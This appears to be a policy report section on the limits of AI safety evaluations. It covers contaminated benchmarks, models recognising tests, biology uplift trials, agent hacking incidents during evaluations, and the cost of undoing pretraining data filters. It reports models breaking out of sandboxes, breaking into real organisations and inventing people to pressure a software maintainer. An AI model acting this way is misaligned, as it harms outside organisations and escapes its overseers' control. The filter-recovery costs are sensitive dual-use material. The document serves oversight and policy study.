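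The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own report. The company could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. The reviewers had seen much less material that needed protecting or that could have contradicted the company.

### Test questions in the training data

Even a skilled evaluator with full access to a model can get a wrong answer if the model has already seen the test. SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of real programming problems, shows how hard it is to measure the effect on scores. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit concluding that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability. Some frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, a little over a quarter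 of the set, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. In September the research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

The two faults distort the score in opposite directions, since a model scores too high when it has memorized a solution and too low when it writes a correct but unexpected one. Nobody can work out the model's real ability from the total score alone, because the size of each error depends on that model's training data.

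The effect of training on a danger test's questions depends on what the test measures. Suppose a model can answer 40 per cent of new questions about failed virus experiments. If 50 of the test's 200 questions were in its training data and it remembers all the answers, it will score 110 out of 200, or 55 per cent, enough to cross a threshold of 50 per cent. The developer would then restrict a model that is less capable than its score suggests, which is costly but errs on the side of caution. Some concern would still be justified, since a model that has memorised 50 correct answers about growing viruses knows those 50 things.

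In a test of refusals, the same leak makes a model look safer than it is. If 50 of the test's 200 harmful requests appeared in its training data, and the model refuses all of those but only 70 per cent of the other 150, it will refuse 155 in total, or 78 per cent. An attacker who uses new wording will still succeed 30 per cent of the time.

Hacking tests often use flaws that are already public, so part of a model's score may come from memory. This problem led OpenAI to rebuild its exploit test for Astra. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent of 1,829 published software flaws, compared with 81.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. Finding previously unknown flaws is better evidence. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos found.

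Governments can avoid much of the problem by writing their own questions and keeping them private. In October 2026 Scale AI presented DualChem, a chemistry test it developed with CAISSI. Experts selected its 600 questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions concern realistic chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses, such as how to make a certain kind of molecule. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly, while the best reached roughly 67 per cent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

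Scale's researchers were most surprised by how the models handled risk. The models usually answered questions even after identifying them as possibly dual-use, and they did not refuse more often when a question combined high risk with little benefit. This is useful to a regulator because a test of openly harmful requests would miss this weakness in safeguards.

The accuracy scores are harder to interpret. Scale wants to measure how much a novice gains from a model, but a set of questions cannot show that unless novices are tested too. To decide on a model's release, officials would also need to know how chemists and beginners score on the same questions.

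Private questions can also leak during testing if the developer logs them. The European Commission can require the developer to switch off logging. Instead of reusing questions, an agency can write new ones for each round, but scores from different rounds are then harder to compare.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, when a model recognises that it is being tested, is another reason to doubt test results. It can occur even if the model has never seen the particular test. Testers can look for signs of it in what the model writes, including its reasoning before it answers, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 showed these signs more often than any other recent Claude model.

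Anthropic therefore also examines what happens inside the model. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each record of its behaviour, and an AI judge gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares the rates Anthropic has published for its automated behavioural tests.

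| Model | Share of test records scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Charnock and colleagues note that the evaluation group Apollo raised the same concern in 2025 about the low rates of deception in tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI and Anthropic use different measures, so their results can indicate a trend within each company's models but can't be compared with each other. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that awareness is more common than the company believes.

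These rates measure how often a model recognises a test, but not how it would have behaved if it hadn't. cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about how much, or in which direction, recognising a test changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. A developer could estimate this effect by running the same scenario twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with as many of them as possible removed.

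Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a model's actions. It ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. The newest model may be better behaved, or it may only be better at recognising when it is being tested.

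Opus 5.5 broke out in only 3.3 per cent of scenarios, although its awareness rate was almost the same as that of Mythos 5.1. This is some evidence of better behaviour, because greater awareness is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. But Anthropic measured awareness in a different set of tests, so the comparison cannot rule out that these models recognised that they were in a sandbox.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about how someone might be evaluating them respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising. Its experiments suggest that what a model thinks a test is for helps explain the gap. For instance, a model that thinks a scenario is a hacking exercise might assume it is supposed to get past the obstacles in it.

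The same study gives a reason to keep such tests. Models that did better in them tended to do better in real use, so the results could still rank models even when they gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour. A ranking can help a gate that compares a new model with an older one, but checking whether the rate of some dangerous act stays below a fixed limit requires the rate itself.

Awareness affects capability tests as well, since a model that recognises one could respond by sandbagging.

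Evaluators disagree more about the remedy than about the trend. The remedy depends on how models come to recognise tests. They may learn from their training data what AI tests look like. System cards, research papers and evaluators' reports describe test scenarios in detail, and developers collect much of their training text from the internet. If this is the main cause, removing such documents before training might help.

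OpenAI's account gives more support to another explanation, that more capable models are better at noticing when something is artificial. They detect inconsistent replies from simulated tools, invented data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a certain response. OpenAI has tried to make its tests more realistic by starting from real conversations with users, but the simulated tools can still reveal that the model is being tested. Removing documents about testing would not prevent a model from noticing such faults.

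Researchers cannot separate the two causes using the published awareness rates, because those rates come from finished models that had probably read about AI testing and also had the skill. They could separate them by training two models that are identical except that one sees no text about AI testing, then comparing how often each recognises a test.

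## Trials with people and incidents in the real world

Testers build the setting for every test of a finished model, and a regulator can rely on the result only if it predicts what happens outside that setting. Trials can check this for misuse by measuring what people achieve with a model's help. For models that act without instructions, the best check so far is reports of what they have done to real organisations.

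### Beginners in a laboratory

The largest public trial of beginners in a physical laboratory took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help people learn the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a stand-in virus that is not known to cause disease.

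The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with a stocked laboratory and a list of goals but no instructions. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and advised on its design but did not control it.

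The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five without them (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Other results were more favourable to the models. People who had them did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without. They also got further on 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that a model multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a reduction of about a quarter, no effect, or more than a doubling.

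### What a trial of this size can detect

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group would finish, and about 75 people per group would have given them 90 per cent power to detect that difference. But the tasks were much harder than they expected, and a trial with nine successes in total provides little information.

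The researchers calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the share of people who finish from 6.6 per cent to about 12 per cent. A trial like this one would have roughly a 75 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the share to about 17 per cent. By a standard approximation, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling would require a little over 300 people in each group.

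The trial shows that mid-2025 models did not make the whole sequence easy. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of the people with access to models would finish it, about five times the actual share.

A small trial will usually find no significant improvement, so a company should not treat that result as showing that a model is safe. It could instead decide whether it would accept an improvement at the upper end of the interval, here 2.6-fold.

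The conditions were also harder than those of a real attack in some ways and easier in others. Participants could not study at home, ask another person for help or continue after eight weeks, as a determined attacker could. But the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

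### Why the same models look stronger on paper

Models of the same generation helped beginners much more in a trial done entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People without models answered about 5 per cent correctly, and people with models more than 17 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, and the accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high.

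On a set of virology questions, beginners using models scored 27.7 per cent, while experts without models scored 22.2 per cent. Models alone often scored higher than beginners using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, models alone scored about 49 per cent and beginners using models about 25 per cent.

The two trials suggest several reasons why a high score on a question set may not lead to success in a laboratory. An expert who writes a question has already identified the problem and described it in the right terms, while a beginner with a dish of dying cells has to notice that something is wrong and work out what to ask. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the people with models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. But lack of effort does not seem to fully explain the results, since people who used the models more were not clearly better at growing cells.

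Beginners also struggle to recognise a wrong answer. When participants had to assemble DNA, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with access to models submitted their first orders sooner than those without, but the two groups' orders were correct about as often. Some skills are hard to learn from text, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

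A laboratory project fails if any essential step fails, but a question set scores each answer separately. Suppose a project has three independent steps and a beginner has a 40 per cent chance of completing each. The chance of finishing is 6.4 per cent. If a model raises the chance at each step to 50 per cent, the chance of finishing rises to 12.5 per cent. Modest help at each step can therefore nearly double the number of people who finish, and a trial of 153 people would probably not detect that increase. Hong and colleagues estimate a smaller increase for the full sequence, about 1.3 times, but the interval around their estimate is just as wide.

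How much a model helps also depends on what information people already have. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, everyone received the key scientific paper, and people with models did no better than those without. The result is less certain because the instructions contained a mistake and the models refused some requests, but it suggests that much of the models' help came from finding the right information.

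Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 per cent of the people with access to models did not indicate any difficulty getting past safeguards. They conclude that the safeguards barely hindered anyone. A count of refused requests would be stronger evidence, because people may not have mentioned every refusal.

### Trials move more slowly than releases

Developers have used trials in release decisions. According to Zhang and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models gave participants in Anthropic's own trials notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues also note that earlier uplift studies were very small, with as few as 8 to 10 participants. A pilot study in a real laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), was also too small to produce significant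 results. Its organisers found it more useful for watching how people worked with the model, and they identified several points where controls might limit misuse.

A larger trial is more informative but takes too long for most gates. Hong and colleagues' laboratory sessions alone lasted eight weeks, nearly twice the 30 days of government access under the June executive order. The models also changed during the trial. Participants received GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The results appeared in February 2026, when Anthropic was already assessing Claude Opus 4.6.

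A trial in which an old model gave people little help doesn't show that a newer one is safe. A worrying result stays relevant for longer, because a more capable successor will probably help people at least as much. Trials may be most useful for interpreting quicker tests. If researchers ran similar trials on several generations of models, they could learn how much real uplift tends to accompany a given test score. So far, a developer has at most a few data points for estimating this relationship.

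### Three testers, three sets of incidents

A model can attack a computer system itself, without needing a beginner to carry out its advice. In 2026, several models did so against organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

The most serious case was the intrusion into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of it to an internal research model that the company did not plan to release. The model was running with reduced safeguards in a hacking evaluation. Its agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they reached the internet, shared discoveries with one another and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to their test tasks. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

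The first signs appeared on 12 May, during training. One OpenAI team noticed some of the behaviour later that month, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed an intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI commissioned an outside analysis from METR and Redwood Research but, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Readers therefore depend mainly on OpenAI's own account of the missed signs in May and June.

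The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations in six of those runs. The instructions described an offline simulation, but the models were online. In the case with the most serious impact, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

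AISI found its own case on 28 July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure what the models could do. AISI has found no evidence that the actions caused harm.

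### What earlier tests had and had not predicted

High hacking scores had correctly indicated that these models could attack real systems, but the scores may have been too low. Before the incident, 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board during the intrusion. The agents were breaking into a company while the evaluation would have scored them as failing. The models therefore did more damage than a count of solved tasks would have led anyone to expect, whereas in the biology trials people achieved less than the models' scores suggested.

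Tests of behaviour had given much less warning. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment of this severity. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting clues about whether the setting was real. When it built one after the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. A test of the finished model could therefore have found the problem if somebody had thought of the scenario. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the newer models acted only after stating that the setting was simulated, which it was.

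Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. It later replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer evidence that the targets were real, and the model's actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and was reckless in pursuing its task.

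Some of the earliest evidence was in training records. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to repeat it in the evaluation. If so, searching the training text for dangerous documents would probably have missed the cause, because it lay in what the tasks rewarded. Anthropic searched its training data and records for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. The biased reasoning also did not become more common as training continued.

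### When a gate comes too late

A check at release could not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI never planned to release the model responsible. The House bill has the same gap because it ties NSA reviews to release. California's SB 53 requires summaries of internal risks, but these cannot stop a test.

Approval of a product also does not cover every version of the model inside it. Mythos 5 was already available to vetted partners when AISI tested it without the usual filters. Anthropic found that the filters on Fable 5, which has the same weights, would have blocked the three incidents the company disclosed in July. A reviewer could reasonably have approved Fable 5 for release, but the unfiltered model would have been just as dangerous in the next evaluation.

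Developers therefore need an approval step before they test a powerful model with its safeguards off. This is difficult because the tests are supposed to show how much containment a model needs, but the developer has to choose the containment first. One solution is to assume that a new model is at least as capable as the strongest earlier one, begin with closely contained tests, and require a separate decision before giving it more access. Developers would also have to review that decision for each generation. AISI writes that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

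The first signs at OpenAI appeared during training, so even a gate before evaluation would have come too late to catch them. Catching such signs requires monitoring throughout training and someone with the authority to stop the run.

The tight restrictions that come with earlier gates make a test less realistic. Live monitoring that blocks only actions against outside targets could preserve more of the realism. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviours seen in its incidents. A different set of monitors, which review the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led them to classify the setting as simulated.

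A check that can block a model's release is still necessary, because release gives far more people a chance to misuse the model. AISI has seen no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and Anthropic thinks such activity is unlikely in ordinary use.

### The American practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. The agencies drew partly on CAISSI's experience of testing frontier models securely. The document uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because, according to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order tells federal agencies to do so.

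The practices cover "control incidents" and near-misses. In a control incident, an agent takes significant action that nobody instructed it to take and that compromises the limits on its task or human oversight of it. The Vanguard USA describes the recommendations for five stages.

| Stage | What the agencies recommend |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Give agents only the access their task requires, test the controls before relying on them, and have outside auditors assess them |
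| Detection | Define what each agent may do, place markers that reveal when one has gone beyond its limits, and test the monitors |
| Response | Decide in advance when to shut agents down, and preserve the model and its surroundings for investigators |
| Recovery | Check that monitoring, logging and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents |
| Reporting | Meet legal duties, share incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA, and tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate |

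The agencies also recommend that an organisation start or resume a training run, evaluation or deployment only if its senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. This would add a check at the stages where the summer's incidents began. But the recommendation is voluntary, and the leaders would be judging their own company's risk. According to The Vanguard USA, Congress is considering a narrower but compulsory rule, a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

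The definition leaves out one danger that can come from training data. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, the agencies treat actions caused by an intentionally backdoored model as instructed, so those actions do not count as the primary cause of a control incident. This sensibly separates an attacker's work from a model's own departure from its task, but the operator may not know at the start of an investigation which of the two caused the incident.

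TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, objects that NIST's guidance is written for AI developers and neglects the organisations their agents may attack. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST will update its main guide to incident response and may add a part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions.

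### The incidents nobody counts

An incident becomes public only if someone notices it, recognises what it is and discloses it. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. The company found it in August while gathering records for METR. The cluster of reports in July and August may therefore partly reflect when companies started looking.

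After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. A search that could detect only half of such incidents would have had about a 6 per cent chance of finding all four, assuming that each detection was independent. The result gives some reassurance about incidents like the known ones, but it is weaker evidence about incidents that leave different traces, especially if Anthropic designed the search with the known cases in mind.

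The published counts do not show how often models misbehave in general. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12, while Anthropic's July search found breaches in about one in 23,500. AISI counted both attempts and successes in a single difficult exercise with open internet access, whereas Anthropic counted only successful intrusions across many evaluations. AISI's runs were also not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

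Outside counts depend heavily on what companies disclose. The Mitiga executive counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. He estimates the total at more than 80, but readers cannot check his tally. An incident monitor at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, based its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) on a press article about Anthropic's disclosure. A monitor that works this way cannot count incidents that no company has revealed.

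Investigators may also struggle to establish what happened. Participants at a May 2026 workshop warned that ordinary security monitoring may miss unauthorised actions by agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Incidents are also hard to reproduce, because a model can respond differently to similar inputs.

A company that never searches its records will have no incidents to report, and may look safer than one that searches carefully. Regulators could reduce this problem by asking developers how many records they searched and how. Developers could also hide simulated incidents among the records and report what share of them the search found, so outsiders could estimate how many real incidents it missed.

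## Experiments that remove data before training

Trials and incident reports show what people or models did, but not which training data made it possible. To find that out, researchers train two models with the same design, size and amount of training, but leave the material in question out of one. A large difference in some ability then almost certainly comes from the missing material. Outsiders cannot run this comparison on a finished model such as Mythos Preview, which is one reason the origin of its hacking skill is still disputed.

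Researchers test the filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subject, and then on other subjects, because a filter that also damages a model's general ability is of little use. Finally, they simulate an attack by training the filtered model on the missing subject until it catches up with the unfiltered one, and record how much training this takes. This amount measures the filter's tamper resistance, which matters most for open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can train it in the same way.

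### A language model without the dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied this design in *Deep Ignorance* to biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The team came from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), AISI and the University of Oxford.

Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for technical terms from a fixed list. More than 90 per cent of documents pass this search and go straight into the training data. A small language model then reads the rest and decides which to remove. The whole process uses less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the main model.

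The researchers trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, they skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search caught, about 8 per cent of the total. They repeated a little of the remaining text so that the filtered and unfiltered models had the same amount of training.

To measure the effect of removing data, the researchers used public questions about related but harmless biology. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing should score 25 per cent, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version of the test in which the model rates each answer separately.

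On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models with circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after training to scramble a model's internal processing of harmful text. The researchers saw no loss of common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

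Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts from a few documents to explain a laboratory technique, but can be offensive or too compliant without having seen any particular document. If they are right, developers still have to train a filtered model to behave well.

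### Resistance to further training

The researchers then trained the models on biology text for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added afterwards. Even training on unrelated encyclopaedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores.

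O'Brien and colleagues tried no attack longer than 10,000 steps, so their results don't show how much more training the filter could withstand. They acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a large amount, because anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. A later estimate puts the computing cost of one such attack at about $50.

Finding suitable text may cost much more. The test questions and their accompanying texts cost over $200,000 to produce, and the researchers think that assembling good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. An attacker would not need to do this work if somebody else had already published the material.

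Filtering the training data also cannot stop a model from using information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well, while models with circuit breaking did much worse, so the two safeguards complement each other. But no combination withstood an attack that used both further training and a supplied passage.

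One objection is that a person who already has the right passage hardly needs the model. The trial by Zhang and colleagues gives this some support, since everyone in it had the key paper and people with a model did no better than those without one. The objection is weaker when a task requires finding and combining information from many papers, because a filtered model with a search tool could still do much of that work.

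### The effect grows with the size of the model

Frontier models are far larger than those in these experiments, so it matters whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested this on protein models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins much as a language model learns from words. Scientists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will change what a protein does. Developers usually release them with open weights.

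The researchers, some of them from AISI, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. At every size, the filtered model was worse at predicting viral protein sequences, and the gap widened with each increase in size. Filtering hardly changed performance on non-viral proteins.

The models' predictions about mutations show the same pattern. The researchers compared each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation in which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Filtering lowered the correlation for viral proteins by 0.068 in the model with 650 million parameters and by 0.124 in the largest. It made no clear difference in the smaller models.

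Larger models normally benefit more from viral data, so they lose more when it is removed. Between the smallest and largest sizes, correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models but by only 0.071, or 36 per cent as much, for the filtered ones. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models improved 99 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones.

These averages combine very different results for different viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, account for more than three-quarters of the largest model's loss in sequence prediction. On mutations in the influenza family, filtering made almost no difference. A filter cannot remove an ability that the unfiltered model barely had, so a good average result is weak evidence about any particular virus. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so small differences between sizes are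 unreliable.

Removing text also had a larger effect on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual words and phrases as well as whole documents, because a model can learn from fragments. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from French phrases quoted in English web pages.

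When they removed medical words and phrases from the training data, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was much less effective, and the result matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. The model trained without medical words and phrases scored close to chance on two medical exams. It lost a little ability in biology, a related subject, but none in other fields.

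Together, these experiments are strong evidence that some abilities depend on particular data. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some groups of viruses, most of the drop in performance was on those groups. In subjects like these, a reviewer who knows what data a developer left out can reasonably guess what the model will do badly, at least until someone trains it further.

### What it costs to restore the ability

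Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins. At every model size, this restored average performance on the two viral tasks they tracked to the unfiltered model's level. For the largest model, the recovery took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations). They give a range because they tested the model only at intervals.

An H100, a widely used AI chip, can in theory do about 990 trillion calculations per second. The researchers assume that 34 per cent of this is usable, or roughly 337 trillion. At that speed, 24 exaFLOPs take about 71,000 seconds, or 20 hours, which costs $79 at $4 an hour. The lower estimate is 12 hours and $47.

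The table gives the cost of restoring sequence prediction at each size, with the smaller models priced at the same rate.

| Parameters | Computing needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Less than 0.04 exaFLOPs | Less than $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs | $47 to $79 |

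Training the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, on 315 billion tokens took roughly 5,700 exaFLOPs, based on the common rule of thumb that training needs about six calculations per parameter for each token. Undoing the filter therefore took less than 0.5 per cent of the computing used to train the model.

These figures leave out the cost of finding the data. That is reasonable for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are public, but it would be misleading for a subject where the useful material is secret or scattered.

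The largest filtered model gained some of the missing ability without seeing the removed data. After the researchers trained it on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed 63 per cent of the original gap in predicting viral mutations. The unfiltered model improved more from the same training, so the filter still made some difference. But a developer cannot assume a filter will keep its full effect when customers fine-tune a model on harmless data.

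### Is a filter harder to undo in a larger model?

Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of their original training data to recover, while Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share.

Much of this disagreement may come from how much text the two teams used to train their models. Rathi and Radford followed standard practice and trained larger models on more text, so their largest model had roughly 30 times as much as their smallest. Maiwald and colleagues used the same amount for every model. Suppose recovery always takes 100 million tokens. That is 1 per cent of the training text for a model trained on 10 billion tokens, and 0.1 per cent for one trained on 100 billion. As models grow, the share falls in the first design and stays the same in the second, although the attacker needs the same amount of text in both. The teams also used different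 kinds of data and filters, which could explain the rest of the disagreement.

The evidence for a growing share is also weaker at the top of the range. The 3-billion-parameter model needed 3 to 6 times as much computing to recover as the 650-million-parameter model. But it uses about 4 times as much computing per token, so it may have needed no more data.

Researchers also disagree about how much better filtering is than unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, restoring the removed knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after filtering out words and phrases as it did after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many after filtering out whole documents.

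The total cost to an attacker is what matters to a regulator, and it rises with model size because each token needs more computing. If a protein model 100 times as large needed the same amount of data to recover, the computing would cost up to about $8,000. That would deter a casual user but not a determined group. This is a rough extrapolation that nobody has tested on a model of that size.

Attackers also need skill, since not everyone who could pay for the computing knows how to train a model. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that this barrier is fragile, because AI companies are trying to build models that can do this work themselves. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* makes a similar point about biological models and concludes that, in practice, filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them. An attacker could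 use a general coding model, which may have passed its own tests, to undo the effect of filtering on a specialised model.

### Attacks on a released genome model

Two teams tested the filter on Evo 2, an open-weight model that scientists already use. Its developers trained it on DNA sequences but left out those of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Both teams used the 7-billion-parameter version.

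In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a genome language model on viruses that infect humans and another, as a control, on viruses that infect bacteria. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better. On 12 human viruses that neither copy had been trained on, the first copy scored 3.55, the control 3.73 and the original model 3.83. The difference between the first copy and the control was not statistically significant, so the first copy's improvement over the original may not have come from training on human viruses.

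The researchers also tested whether the models could predict which mutations help the virus that causes Covid-19 to evade antibodies. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the copy trained on human viruses scored 0.59, while the original and the control did no better than guessing. Further training had restored a weak ability, but a specialised tool scored 0.8, so an attacker could have found a better tool elsewhere.

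Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found faster recovery in some cases. When the researchers trained the model on close relatives of an unseen virus species, it predicted that species about as well as harmless DNA after less than one hour of H100 time. With more distant relatives, much longer training helped only a little or not at all. About 29 hours of training, or roughly $116 at $4 an hour, raised the model's average correlation on viral mutations from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model trained without a filter.

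They also found useful information about viruses in Evo 2's internal states before any further training. A simple statistical model fitted to those states made predictions comparable to those from a model trained on unfiltered data. Evo 2 had therefore learned more about viruses than its ordinary output showed.

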